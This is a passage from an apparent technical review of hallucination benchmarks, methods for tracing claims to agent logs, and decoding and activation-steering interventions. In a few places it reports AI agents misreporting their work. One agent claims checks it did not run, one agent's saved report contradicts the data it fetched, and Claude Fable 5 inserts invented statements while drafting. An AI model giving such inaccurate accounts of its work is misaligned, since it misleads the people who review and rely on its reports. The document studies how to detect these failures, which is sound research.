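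They propose telling the model, in the question itself, how confident it must be. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs *t*/(1 − *t*) points, where *t* is the required confidence. A model that has probability *p* of being right has an expected score for answering of

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*).

This is above zero when *p*(1 − *t*) > (1 − *p*)*t*. Multiplying out gives *p* − *pt* > *t* − *pt*, which reduces to *p* > *t*. Answering therefore raises the expected score exactly when the model's confidence exceeds the stated threshold.

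| Threshold *t* | Penalty for a wrong answer | Expected score for answering at 60% confidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | +0.6 |
| 0.5 | 1 | +0.2 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.0 |

Kalai and colleagues give the penalty for a threshold of *t* = 0.75 as 2, but their formula gives 3. A penalty of 2 corresponds to *t* = 2/3.

Penalties for wrong answers are an old idea, used in the American SAT and several Indian entrance exams. Kalai and colleagues add that the threshold should be explicit and built into mainstream benchmarks, rather than into separate hallucination tests that developers can ignore. If the threshold is hidden, a cautious model scores better under a harsh penalty and a bold one under a mild penalty, so no imperfect model is best under both. If the question states the threshold, one model can adapt and do well at every setting. Evaluators can test for this by asking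 the same questions at several thresholds and checking that errors fall as the threshold rises.

Humanity's Last Exam was one of the nine benchmarks that gave no credit for abstaining. Artificial Analysis now uses a multiple-choice version of it with an added option to decline. The firm includes this version in its index for decision models, which pick from fixed options, but not in its main ranking of general models.

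The rule has limits, some of which Kalai and colleagues acknowledge. It treats all errors as equally bad and doesn't account for hedged or partial answers, such as "some time in the 1930s" for the year a bridge opened. The ideal penalty would match the harm an error does, but that harm varies with the user and the task, so any stated threshold will be somewhat arbitrary. A model also has to estimate its own confidence well to benefit from the rule.

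Kalai and colleagues wrote the rule for single questions, but it extends easily to a ledger. Each supported claim earns a point, each unsupported claim loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points, and a claim the model leaves out earns nothing. At *t* = 0.5, the earlier answer in the example scores 20 − 5 = 15 and the later one 9 − 1 = 8. At *t* = 0.75, the later answer scores higher, with 9 − 3 = 6 against 20 − 15 = 5.

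The intervention breaks even at a threshold of about 73%, because the later answer has 11 fewer supported claims and 4 fewer unsupported ones, and 11 out of 15 is about 73%. The intervention was worthwhile for readers who would rather do without claims that are right only 73% of the time. It is easier to ask a hospital or a newspaper whether it wants such claims than how many facts it wants per answer.

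### The "hallucination rate" in AA-Omniscience

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, runs AA-Omniscience, the best-known current benchmark that penalises guessing. Version 1.1 has 3,000 questions from fields such as law, health, business and software engineering. According to the company's *Intelligence Benchmarking*, each model answers each question once, in its own words and without tools, so the test measures what a model can recall and whether it declines to answer when it can't.

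The benchmark yields three measures. Accuracy is the share of all questions that the model answers correctly. The net score, as Artificial Analysis (2025) explained at the launch, gives +1 for a correct answer, −1 for an incorrect one and 0 for an abstention, which is Kalai and colleagues' rule at *t* = 0.5. The third measure is the hallucination rate:

hallucination rate = incorrect / (incorrect + partly correct + not attempted).

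The rate is the share of wrong guesses among the questions the model did not answer correctly.

In November, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) put the rate at 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum reasoning effort. In late October, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reported 50% for Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort, and 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon, both at high effort. Much less than 59% of what GPT-6.2 Astra states is false, because most of its answers are correct and the rate leaves those out.

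The published figures give a rough estimate of the share of all questions that each model got wrong. This share equals the hallucination rate multiplied by the share of questions not answered correctly, or accuracy minus the net score. Gemini 4 Carbon answered 58% of questions correctly and has a hallucination rate of 11%, so it got 11% of the other 42% wrong, or about 5% of all questions. The table adds Claude Fable 5.2, which has the highest accuracy.

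| Model and effort | Hallucination rate | Correct, % of all questions | Wrong, % of all questions | Wrong, % of correct and wrong answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, maximum | 59% | 65–79 | 12–21 | 14–24 |
| Claude Fable 5.2, maximum | about 57% | 79 | 12 | 13 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, maximum | 50% | 65 | 17 | 21 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, high | 11% | 58 | 5 | 7 |
| Gemini 4 Argon, high | 4% | 48 | 2 | 4 |

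The Fable rate and the Opus accuracy are calculated from each model's other figures. The range for GPT-6.2 Astra is based on its rank, second to Fable 5.2 in accuracy. Fable 5.2's hallucination rate is about five times Carbon's. Per hundred questions, Fable gave 12 wrong answers to Carbon's 5, but it also gave 21 more correct ones.

The rate can rise while errors fall, because the denominator shrinks as a model answers more questions correctly. Suppose a model answers 50 of 100 questions correctly, gets 20 wrong and declines 30. Its rate is 20 out of 50, or 40%. A new version that gets 80 right and 15 wrong and declines 5 makes fewer errors, but its rate is 15 out of 20, or 75%. A model that declined every question would score a perfect 0%. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has a rate of 8%, lower than Carbon's at high effort. Carbon scores 4% at medium effort, so a rate means little without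 its effort setting.

A change in the rate is informative when accuracy is also known. On the benchmark's previous version, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that GPT-6 Astra's rate was 51%, compared with 92% for its predecessor, with no loss of accuracy, so the number of wrong answers must have fallen by at least 44%. The later rise from 50% for GPT-6 Astra to 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra, both on v1.1, is harder to interpret. The newer model still gave fewer wrong answers if it cut the number of questions it failed to answer correctly by more than 15%. The term "hallucination rate" doesn't show which measure is being used either. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's launch post for GPT-6 Astra gave a "hallucination rate" of 4.2% and then 2%.

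A larger score that includes the hallucination rate can fall when a model answers one more question correctly. In its main ranking, Artificial Analysis (2026) gives accuracy a weight of 10% and the complement of the hallucination rate a weight of 5%. With 79 questions in a hundred right, 12 wrong and 9 declined or partly right, Fable 5.2 earns about 10.04 of the 15 available points. If it correctly answered one of the questions it had declined, its accuracy would rise, but its hallucination rate would also rise, from 12 out of 21 to 12 out of 20, and its total would fall to 10.00. The net score avoids this problem because a correct answer always adds a point.

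Even the ranking by net score depends on the penalty for errors. At the score's usual penalty of 1, Fable 5.2 leads with 67, ahead of Carbon at 54 and Argon at 46. At a penalty of 3, the three nearly tie, with scores between 42 and 44. At a penalty of 9, which fits a user who wants at least 90% confidence in an answer, Argon leads with about 29, Carbon has about 16 and Fable 5.2 falls to about −29. These scores show which model suits a cautious user given how the models behave now. A model told about the heavier penalty might decline more questions and score higher, so the ranking could change.

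## Tracing claims to records of an agent's work

Suppose someone gives an AI agent a spreadsheet of traffic counts for the Ostrel Bridge, and the agent replies: "On average, 1,240 lorries cross the bridge each day. I left out 14 days with faulty readings and checked the result against the county's own figures." No published source contains these claims, so the evidence for them is the log of the agent's session, which records the files it opened, the code it ran and the output.

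The absence of a record in an agent's log is stronger evidence against a claim than its absence from a published source. If a complete log has no step in which the agent opened the county's figures, the claim to have checked them is false. But logging software can miss some of an agent's actions, so a log may not be complete. Even a complete log can't show that the work was sound. If the agent's script counted buses as lorries, the log would still contain the same total of 1,240.

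Ordinary logs are also awkward to use as evidence. *From Fluent to Verifiable* (2026) points out that W3C PROV, a web standard for recording how a system produced an output, shows what ran but doesn't clearly link each claim to the evidence for it.

### From the log to the claim

*LEDGER* adds those links. Kim, Miao and Liu built it to run alongside Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and arrange a session's log in layers.

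| Layer | Contents | Made by |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trace records | Messages, commands, outputs and times, with a note of any part of the transcript that the software did not recognise | Fixed code that copies and indexes the transcript |
| Evidence nodes | Related records, such as a command and its output, and objects such as files, tables and plots | A model that reads the records |
| Workflow nodes | Phases of the task, such as planning, inspecting, executing, validating and claiming | The same model |
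| Links | Relations such as "uses", "produces", "checked by" and "supports" | The same model |

Only the trace records directly record what the agent did. The model groups those records and draws the links, so a "supports" link is the model's judgment and can be wrong. The trace records stay available beside the graph, so a reviewer who doubts a link can open the records under it.

In one case study, the agent had to clean a file of hourly air-quality readings and find the typical daily pattern of each pollutant. A reviewer can start from the pattern in the final report and follow the links back to the hourly table and the plot, then to the run that produced them. The first run had failed because the script's table-formatting command needed a package that wasn't installed, and the graph connects the error message to the patches and the successful rerun. The reviewer can open the patches to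 see whether they changed the calculation as well as the formatting. The links continue back to the writing of the script and the agent's first look at the file, which included a preview and a row count.

The pattern could be wrong even if all of these links are right, so somebody also has to read the script. The file marks missing readings in its own way. If the script had averaged those marks as though they were measurements, the table would still have come from the script and the report from the table.

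In the other case study, an agent wrote a new function for NetworkX, a Python library for analysing networks. The first version passed its tests. The agent then looked at how similar functions handle missing points in a network, added a safeguard and a test for it, and ran the tests again. In its closing message, the agent mentioned one passing run. The trace shows which test covered which behaviour, which a reader needs to know to judge what a passing run establishes.

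These two case studies are all the evidence for LEDGER. Kim, Miao and Liu did not measure how often the links are correct, or whether the same log would produce the same graph twice.

### Finding the step where an error entered

Evidence can change as agents pass it to one another. The survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) gives the example of an agent sending another agent a message that contains an unsupported assumption. If the final report repeats the assumption, comparing the report with the original sources will reveal the error but not where it arose.

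Metropolitansky and Larson (2025), in *VeriTrail*, built a method for finding the place. It treats the process as a graph in which each piece of text points to the texts that a model wrote from it. Claimify, their earlier splitter, extracts the claims from the final text, and VeriTrail checks each one backwards:

1. A model reads the texts that went directly into the final answer and selects the sentences that bear on the claim. It returns their ID numbers, and a program discards any number that doesn't exist, so the evidence can't contain an invented sentence.
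2. A model decides whether this evidence fully supports the claim.
3. If it does, the search moves to the inputs of the texts that supplied the evidence. If it doesn't, the search moves to the inputs of every text just checked, in case the first step missed something.
4. The search ends at the original sources, or after a set number of failures in a row.

If an agent's notes support a claim but the pages it took the notes from do not, the error probably entered when the agent wrote the notes. If nothing at any step supports the claim, the error entered when the agent wrote the final answer.

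Microsoft's *VeriTrail*, a shorter account of the method, gives an example. An answer drawn from news articles included the claim that difficulty repairing electric-car batteries contributes to slow car sales in China. In the intermediate text behind the answer, the wording was only that this difficulty "may also contribute". VeriTrail did not find full support for the claim there or one step further back, so it traced the error to the final answer.

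The tests used 734 claims from summaries of 22 books and 560 claims from answers based on 1,479 news articles. In the table, the first figure in each pair is for books and the second for news.

| Method | Unsupported claims caught | Flagged claims that were unsupported | Balanced accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| VeriTrail, stopping after one failure | 86.5% / 89.8% | 44.1% / 55.1% | 84.6% / 83.0% |
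| VeriTrail, stopping after three | 70.8% / 55.9% | 75.6% / 84.5% | 83.6% / 76.3% |
| Search of the sources, then a judge | 69.8% / 57.5% | 39.6% / 66.4% | 76.5% / 74.0% |
| MiniCheck, 7 billion parameters | 60.4% / 43.3% | 29.9% / 75.3% | 69.0% / 69.4% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, reading all the sources | 31.2% / 70.1% | 33.7% / 29.4% | 60.8% / 57.6% |

VeriTrail had the best balanced accuracy, and its stopping rule sets the trade-off between catching unsupported claims and raising false alarms. Stopping after one failure catches most unsupported claims, but about half of the flags are false alarms. The models are old (VeriTrail ran on a 2024 version of GPT-4o). A current model that reads all the sources at once would probably do much better than Gemini 1.5 Pro, but it still wouldn't show where an error began. The human labels in these tests cover only whether the sources support the final claims,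 so the results don't show how often VeriTrail correctly identifies the step where an error began.

### Checks that need no judge

A program can answer some questions about a log without relying on a model's judgment. *AutoResearch* (Kumar, Lagun and colleagues, 2026), a system for automating research, has three such checks. The first compares a file's hash, a short code computed from its contents, with the recorded hash to confirm that the file hasn't changed. The second confirms that the run behind a result finished successfully, and the third recomputes the result from the saved file. Kumar and colleagues don't use the program to decide whether the experiment was a valid test of the claim.

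Checking a numerical claim takes more than finding the same number in the source. In *NumTrace*, Zhu, White and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-6 Astra how many shares of the games company Take-Two Interactive the Point72 investment group held at the end of 2022. The model answered 256, which appears in the filing but is the holding of one firm in the group. The whole group held 2,854,645 shares.

For each number, NumTrace keeps a record with three main parts. The source span is the exact place in a document where the number appears. The meaning covers the company or person, the quantity, the period, the unit, and the scope, such as one firm or a whole group. The derivation shows whether the agent copied the number or calculated it, and from which inputs. A program then gives separate verdicts on whether the digits and arithmetic match the source, whether the number means what the agent claims,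 and whether an authoritative source backs both.

Zhu and colleagues tested three agents on 540 questions about 2,163 documents filed with the US financial regulator. The questions covered company accounts, executives' deferred pay and investors' shareholdings. The percentages below are out of the numbers the program could score.

| Agent | Digits correct | Meaning correct | Right digits, wrong meaning | The same, for shareholdings |
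| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 99.0% | 93.8% | 6.2% | 18.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 98.8% | 94.7% | 5.3% | 17.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 95.2% | 84.6% | 14.9% | 34.3% |

The agents rarely miscopied a number, and between 67.5% and 81.8% of each agent's faulty numbers had the right digits but the wrong meaning. This share is partly due to how the errors were defined. The digit check ignores scale, so an agent that turns $542 into $0.54 million passes it and fails on meaning. Correct arithmetic on the wrong inputs also counts as an error of meaning. Without those calculations, the share falls to between 54% and 72%. The agents' search tool also missed some of the passages they needed, particularly for shareholdings.

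A check without a judge can still be wrong. When Zhu and colleagues fixed faults in their program, the share of Claude's numbers that it marked as having the correct meaning rose from 70.8% to 93.8%, although Claude's answers had not changed. A financial analyst later reviewed 360 of the numbers and estimated that about 20% of those the program still marked as having the wrong meaning were correct. The program also relies on reference answers, built from 216 written rules about how to read the filings. Ordinary company reports have no such answers, so NumTrace is better suited to testing agents than to checking their daily work.

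A text can match its files exactly and still be wrong if the files contain an error. Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, tested six models on 41 questions about an invented collection of financial documents, then built a ledger of 420 rows for the paper's own results. A program found every value in the file that its row named, but a review of the grading found that two questions were defective. Four of the six models did clearly worse when irrelevant documents surrounded the evidence, but only two did once the defective questions were excluded. The program could not catch this problem because the defective questions had already affected the scores in the files.

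### Comparing the log with the result

*Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues, 2026) describes Sauron, a checker that reads both an agent's log, which shows what it tried to do, and the files and accounts it leaves behind, which show what it achieved. In one example, a user asks an agent to track February's spending and update a savings report, and the agent replies that it has done so. Either of the two totals on record would look plausible alone, but the saved report gives $1,147 for Amazon purchases, while the log shows that the agent had retrieved account data with a total of $1,832.48.

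Sauron uses a program to compare exact values. For a claim that needs interpretation, such as the reason for overspending, it gives a separate model only the claim and the cited passage. Each verdict has a receipt that lists its evidence. If Sauron can't retrieve the cited record, it rejects the claim, as it did with a claim that the agent had emailed the report.

Sanayei and colleagues planted faults in 637 runs by a simulated personal assistant and paired each with a clean version. Sauron caught 97% of the faults and raised false alarms on 2% of the clean versions. Two other checkers given the full log caught 74% and 84%, with false alarms on 7% and 13%. In a separate test, removing Sauron's access to the log lowered its F1 score by 0.15. Using a model instead of a program for exact comparisons made no difference to F1, partly because few of the claims in that test were exact. The reason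 to use a program for these comparisons is that anyone can repeat them and get the same result.

### When evidence is withdrawn

A verdict that was correct when it was made can become out of date. If the county withdrew its register of public works, the claim that the Ostrel Bridge opened in 1931 would lose its only evidence, and its verdict should change from supported to missing evidence. Verdicts on claims about an agent's work become out of date more easily, because the agent's results depend on code and data that people often correct.

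Kumar and colleagues' claim ledger handles such changes with support sets. A support set is a group of records that are enough to support the claim together. Suppose an agent claims that lorry traffic on the bridge has risen since 2020. The traffic counts for 2020 and 2026 form one support set, because the claim needs both. An analysis of toll records for the whole period forms another. If *F*(*c*) is the collection of support sets for claim *c*, and *N*(*c*) holds anything else the claim always needs, such as the definition of a lorry, then

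*c* keeps its support if every record in at least one set in *F*(*c*) is still valid, and so is every record in *N*(*c*).

If someone withdraws the 2020 count, the toll records still support the claim. If someone withdraws the toll records too, the claim is no longer supported, even though the 2026 count is sound. A simpler ledger that linked each record to the claim separately would still mark the claim as supported, because the link to the 2026 count would remain.

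Kumar and colleagues replayed 13 real corrections to scientific software, including scikit-learn, a widely used machine learning library. In every case, the claim went from "supported" to "hypothesis" when the correction replaced the old result, and back to "supported" when they attached and verified the new one. The ledger also flagged each sentence that still cited the old result. This shows that the ledger works as intended, but its developers wrote the claims and the links themselves. The ledger can't check whether the new result supports the old wording. If a correction cut the rise in lorry traffic from 20% to 2%, somebody would have to notice that "has risen sharply" no longer fits.

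The ledger can track only the links that someone has entered. When Kumar and colleagues deleted 5% of the true links in artificial tests, 17.2% of the statements that should have lost their support kept it. When they deleted 10%, 24.2% did. Adding false links had a similar effect, because each can look like an alternative source of support. Nobody has measured how completely real agents would enter their links.

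### Right answers with poor evidence

In Zhu and colleagues' test, 37 numbers matched the reference answer even though the agent had attached them to the wrong item, in most cases the wrong period. A benchmark that compares only the final number would mark all 37 correct.

An agent can also find an answer instead of working it out. To test for this, Luo and Peng (2026), in *Success Is Not Self-Explanatory*, planted the correct answer in a source available to the agent and, in a matched version, a wrong answer in the same place. In one setting, scores were 19.1 to 25.9 percentage points higher with the correct answer than with the wrong one. The agent had the same opportunity to look in both versions, so the difference shows that its success depended on the planted value. A log showing only that the agent opened the source would not establish this.

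*TRACER* (2026) describes a subtler fault, in which agents that work with images may cite a retrieved passage for a claim they actually drew from an earlier description of a picture. The cited passage may even support the claim.

Sánchez's example came from writing the paper. While helping with the draft, Claude Fable 5 produced accurate tables from the result files and, in the same session, three invented statements about the study. One misdescribed the purpose of a script, and another claimed that the study didn't test questions that require many steps. The invented statements sounded as confident as the accurate ones, and Sánchez noticed them only because they didn't fit the study's design. This single incident doesn't show how often this happens.

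Sánchez concludes that each statement needs a receipt, a pointer that an outsider can check against an unchanged file, whereas a citation may be only a pointer that the model asserts. A receipt also has to lead to a document that the reader can open. The evidence for this incident does not meet that standard for most readers, because Sánchez left the transcript out of the public files and offers it only to reviewers on request.

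A model's stated confidence is a poor substitute for tracing its claims to records. When the six models in Sánchez's study had to find the evidence among irrelevant documents, they gave 72% of their wrong answers a confidence of at least 80 out of 100. The share was about 50% under a provisional grading that accepted more answers as correct.

### Do traces help people check?

The published evidence for LEDGER involves only its developers, and Kumar and colleagues state that no person has used their ledger in an experiment. The closest user study concerns published papers. *PaperTrail* (Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues, 2026) tested a display that splits a model's answer and its source papers into claims. The display shows which of the answer's claims match the papers, which lack support, and which relevant claims from the papers the answer leaves out.

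The participants were 26 researchers and engineers at NASA. Each edited two drafts of about 300 words, written by a model, on four papers about exploring Mars. They used PaperTrail for one draft and an ordinary display for the other, in random order. The ordinary display showed the source passage when they clicked on a highlighted sentence. Martin-Boyle and colleagues measured reliance on the draft as

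reliance = 1 − (words added, removed or replaced) / (words in the longer version),

leaving out common words such as "the". A participant who changed nothing would score 1.

| Measure | Ordinary display | PaperTrail |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trust in the model (1 to 7) | 4.22 | 3.68 |
| Reliance on the draft (0 to 1) | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| Confidence in their own edits and the final text (1 to 7) | 4.27 | 4.05 |
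| Usability | 5.05 | 4.48 |

Trust and usability fell by statistically significant amounts, while reliance and confidence did not clearly change. Participants became more wary of the model but kept about as much of its text. Martin-Boyle and colleagues suggest that learning a new display in a short session took effort that could have gone into editing. Participants aimed to spend 20 minutes on each task, and PaperTrail took about 90 seconds to answer a new question.

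The measure of reliance can't show whether anyone corrected an error. A participant who found the one false number in a draft and fixed it would score nearly 1, the same as someone who checked nothing. The sample is also small, and 12 of the 38 people who finished the study are missing from the results, some because slow software kept them from using the displays properly.

Chu and colleagues' display, which marked contradicting sentences, helped people find contradictions, but that was their assigned task. PaperTrail's users instead had a draft to finish, and people who review an agent's work are usually in the same position. A fair test of LEDGER would therefore be to plant known errors in an agent's report, give reviewers either the graph or the plain log, and count the errors left in the version they approve.

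## Interventions made while the model answers

A developer can make a model's answers more accurate without retraining it. Huang's review of 116 works covers methods that work while the model answers and don't change its parameters. It sorts these methods into five families by the point at which they act.

| Where the method acts | Examples | Access it needs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Evidence in the prompt | FreshPrompt, Astute RAG | Text in and out, plus a search engine or document collection |
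| Choice of the next word | Context-aware decoding, DoLa | Scores for every possible next word; DoLa also needs readings from inside the model |
| Internal activations | Inference-time intervention | The ability to read and change the model's internal numbers |
| The finished draft | RARR, Chain-of-Verification | Text in and out; RARR also searches |
| The decision to keep a claim | Conformal factuality | Text in and out, plus a set of answers with checked claims |

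Any chat user can add a passage to a prompt or ask for a revision, but changing a model's activations requires running the model oneself, so outsiders can't do it with closed models.

### Adding evidence to the prompt

A search can supply evidence to the model before it writes, as well as to a judge afterwards. Retrieval-augmented generation, which dates from 2020, finds passages that match the question and puts them in the prompt. This can give the model facts it never learned, which adjusting its choice of words cannot do.

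Adding search results to the prompt can greatly improve accuracy on facts that change. FreshPrompt (2024) puts these results in the prompt in an organised form. On 500 questions, many about changing facts or with false premises, it raised GPT-4's accuracy by 47.0 percentage points under strict grading, which checked every statement in the answer. The gain was 31.4 points under grading that mainly checked the central answer, so search also reduced the number of correct answers with a false detail attached. GPT-4 is an old model, but newer models also lack information about events after their training. According to Huang, increasing the number of search results from one to five added 9.2 points under strict grading, while going from ten to fifteen added only 2.0.

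Adding evidence can fail to help because the search finds the wrong thing. Suppose someone asks where the designer of the Ostrel Bridge was born. The system must first find the designer, then search for that person's birthplace. If the first search wrongly returns Marta Velling, the second may find an accurate account of Velling's birth, and the system will give a well-sourced answer about the wrong person.

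Even when the search finds the right passage, the model may ignore it, especially in a long prompt, where the passage's position matters. To tell a failed search from an ignored passage, a developer can put a verified passage directly in the prompt. If the model then answers correctly, the search was at fault. A second test substitutes a plausible false passage to check whether the model accepts whatever passage it is given. One study in Huang's review found that models were highly receptive to a coherent false account when it was their only outside source.

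Astute RAG (2025) tries to handle such conflicts by tracking where each passage came from. The model writes what it remembers about the question, and the system labels these passages as the model's own and the others as retrieved. The model then groups the accounts that agree and resolves the disagreements. In an experiment that removed only the labels, accuracy fell by 2.1 points on the Natural Questions dataset, rose by 0.7 points on TriviaQA, and fell by 0.6 points overall. These small differences in opposite directions are weak evidence that labels help a model choose the right source. The labels are still worth keeping, because a person who builds a ledger from the answer needs to know which passages came from outside the model.

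### Changing the choice of words

A language model writes one token at a time. At each step it gives every possible next token a probability, and the software then picks one. Contrastive decoding changes these probabilities by comparing two predictions. In Huang's notation, the score of a candidate word *w* is

*s*(*w*) = *a* log *p*₊(*w*) − *b* log *p*₋(*w*),

where *p*₊ is the prediction the developer prefers, *p*₋ is a reference prediction that lacks something, and *a* and *b* are weights. A word gains if the preferred prediction favours it more strongly than the reference does.

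Context-aware decoding (2023) uses this formula to make a model follow a passage in its prompt. The preferred prediction comes from the full prompt, and the reference comes from the question alone. The weights are *a* = 1 + γ and *b* = γ, where γ sets the strength of the contrast.

Suppose the county history in the prompt names Jonas Petrie as the designer of the Ostrel Bridge, but the model has learned from somewhere that it was Velling. With γ = 1 and natural logarithms, the scores could be:

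| Next word | Probability with the passage | Probability without it | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Petrie | 0.40 | 0.05 | 2 log 0.40 − log 0.05 = 1.16 |
| Velling | 0.55 | 0.80 | 2 log 0.55 − log 0.80 = −0.97 |

Even with the passage, the model gave "Velling", the word from its memory, a higher probability than "Petrie". After the contrast, "Petrie" had a probability of about 89% if these were the only two candidates.

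The formula needs a safeguard against very unlikely words. A stray word whose probability is 0.01 with the passage and 0.00001 without it would score 2.30, higher than both names. Decoders therefore usually consider only words that are plausible under the preferred prediction.

The contrast can also replace a correct answer with a wrong one when the passage and the model's memory agree. Suppose the correct name, "Petrie", has a probability of 0.88 with the passage and 0.80 without it, while "Velling", which also appears in the passage, has 0.10 and 0.005. "Petrie" then scores −0.03 and "Velling" 0.69, because the formula lowers the scores of names that were already probable without the passage.

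Lee, Park and Lim (2026), in *Two Views, Two Strengths*, tested context-aware decoding on six open models with up to 14 billion parameters. Compared with ordinary sampling, the method raised the average score by 7.8 points on passages that contradicted what the models had learned, and lowered it by 2.1 points on passages that agreed. Doubling the method's strength increased the drop on passages that agreed to 7.7 points.

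The first figure measures faithfulness to the passage supplied, not factual accuracy. One of the two tests took real passages and replaced the correct answer with another name, and the other used passages that supported a false option. In both, the models earned points for repeating the falsehood. This is the right behaviour for summarising a document or answering from a user's own files. But if the prompt contained the tourist website's wrong date of 1913 for the bridge, context-aware decoding would make the model more likely to repeat it.

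Lee and colleagues reduced the damage by separating the passage from the instruction to use it, which the question-only reference removes together. Their method runs the model on two altered prompts, one with an unrelated passage and one with an instruction to ignore the passage and answer from memory, then applies a separate contrast for each. It gained 7.2 points on contradicting passages and 0.8 on agreeing ones. It made 3.7% of the correct answers on agreeing passages wrong, compared with 7.1% for context-aware decoding, but it needs three runs of the model per token instead of two.

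DoLa, short for Decoding by Contrasting Layers, works without a passage. A model processes text through a stack of layers, and software can read a prediction from an early layer as well as from the last one. *Does Less Hallucination Mean Less Creativity?* (2025) explains that DoLa picks the early layer whose prediction differs most from the final layer's and subtracts that early layer's scores from the final scores. This favours words that become more likely as the text passes through the layers. The hope is that such words reflect facts the model has worked out, but Huang points out that they can equally reflect a mistake in which the model grows more confident.

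DoLa's best-known results come from TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. Graders mark each answer as truthful or not and as informative or not, so "I have no comment" is truthful but uninformative. With LLaMA-33B, a model from 2023, DoLa raised the share of answers that were both truthful and informative from 31.7% to 49.1%. The model declined to answer less often, which raised the informative share from 69.0% to 92.4%, but it also stated more falsehoods, which lowered the truthful share from 62.5% to 56.4%.

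*Attention-Guided Layer Selection for Contrastive Decoding in Large Language Models* (2026) presents a newer variant that chooses the layer from the model's attention patterns and does at least as well as DoLa on TruthfulQA and a second benchmark. In these tests the model scored ready-made answers, and the variant has not yet been tested on free-form writing.

Some of the gains reported for contrastive decoding may also be achievable with greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely word and needs no extra computation. Many studies compare contrastive decoding with random sampling, in which the software sometimes picks an unlikely word. *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs* (2026) compared all three methods on models that describe images. With one Qwen model, 31.2% of captions produced by sampling mentioned an object that wasn't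 in the picture, compared with 28.8% for contrastive decoding and 22.8% for greedy decoding. Greedy decoding also did best on the other two models. Lee and colleagues used sampling as their baseline too, so greedy decoding might account for part of their gains, although it couldn't have corrected the bridge example, where the wrong name was the more likely one.

### Changing internal activations

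Activations are the numbers that a model computes internally as it processes text. Inference-time intervention, a method from 2023, changes them in the model's attention heads, the components that carry information from one part of the text to another. The developer first runs the model on true and false answers and records the activations of each head. A probe, which is a small classifier, then learns to tell the true answers from the false ones using one head's activations. The developer keeps the heads with the most accurate probes and, whenever the model answers a question, shifts their activations:

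*h*′ = *h* + α*v*.

Here *h* is the head's original activation, *v* is a direction from false answers towards true ones, and α is the strength of the push along *v*.

With LLaMA-7B, the share of TruthfulQA answers that were both truthful and informative rose from 30.5% to 42.3%. But the model got worse at predicting ordinary web text. Its cross-entropy, a measure of prediction error, rose from 2.16 to 2.41, so it gave a typical next token about 22% less probability.

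Pushing a model's activations along a direction that predicts truth may not make its answers more accurate. Suppose most of the false answers in the examples contained the word "not". A probe could separate the two groups with a direction that represents negation, and pushing along it would make the model write "not" less often without making it more accurate. Even a direction that does track truth could be a by-product that later layers ignore, in which case pushing along it wouldn't change the answers.

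Huang recommends several controls. Matched statements with reversed labels show whether the probe has learned the form of the sentence, and paraphrases show whether it depends on the wording. A push of the same size in a random direction shows how much of the effect comes from merely disturbing the model. One study pushed activations from true to false and from false to true, and measured how far the model's true-or-false decisions moved. This is better evidence of a causal role than a probe's accuracy, but it tests how the model labels statements, not how it writes answers.

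Changing activations now has the most works of the five families in Huang's collection, with 48, including 29 from 2026, though the review deliberately concentrates on this area. Inference-time intervention shifts the activations in the same way for every answer. Many later methods adjust the shift to the model's current state, or rotate the activations instead of adding to them. Others block the part of the shift that would disturb the model's attention. The review doesn't give accuracy gains for these designs, and many were built to control behaviour in general, such as style, rather than factual accuracy.

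An intervention can raise average accuracy while spoiling answers that were right. Accuracy rises by 5 points if an intervention corrects 5 wrong answers in 100 and spoils none, but also if it corrects 20 and spoils 15. The second intervention would be a poor choice for a model whose users already rely on its answers. Huang therefore proposes reporting the share of wrong answers that an intervention corrects separately from the share of right answers that it spoils.

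### The older methods on newer models

DoLa and inference-time intervention became known for improving models that scored poorly on TruthfulQA. *A Controlled Study of Decoding-Time Truthfulness Methods on Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (Sun, 2026) retested them on models trained to follow instructions, which start from a much higher score. Most of the detailed results are for Llama 3 8B, a small model from 2024. The table shows the change from greedy decoding in the share of TruthfulQA answers that another Llama model judged both truthful and informative.

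| Method | Questions | Change in percentage points |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DoLa, best of seven settings | 200 | −1.0 |
| Contrastive decoding | 100 | −2.0 |
| Inference-time intervention, best strength | 100 | −2.0 |
| Slightly random sampling | 817 | +1.0 |
| Self-critique: the model criticises and rewrites its answer | 817 | +3.1 |
| Chain of thought: the model reasons in writing first | 200 | +12.0 |

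None of the three older methods helped by this measure, but asking the model to reason first helped a lot. The tests of the older methods are too small to rule out a modest gain or loss. For another method, Sun calculated an interval from −13 to +5 points on 100 questions. Sun also had to rewrite DoLa's original software, which didn't work with Llama 3. Still, given these results, the gains of 12 to 17 points that DoLa's developers reported on older models are unlikely to carry over to Llama 3.

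Contrastive decoding raised the share of truthful answers from 66% to 93%, but the share of informative answers fell from 69% to 61%. Although its combined score was two points lower, someone who mainly wants to avoid false statements might prefer the contrastive version.

Sun's comparison doesn't test the leading models of late 2026, since GPT-6 Astra was used only as a judge. Outsiders can't apply DoLa or inference-time intervention to a closed model like Astra because they can't access its layers. They can still supply evidence, ask for reasoning, or check and revise the finished answer.

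### Revising a draft

Revision starts with claims the model has already written. RARR (2023) searches for evidence on the claims in a draft, checks whether the evidence supports them, and edits the unsupported ones. It takes in text and returns text, so it works with closed models and old documents. Chen and colleagues' workflow follows the same pattern, using a ledger to return doubtful claims to the author.

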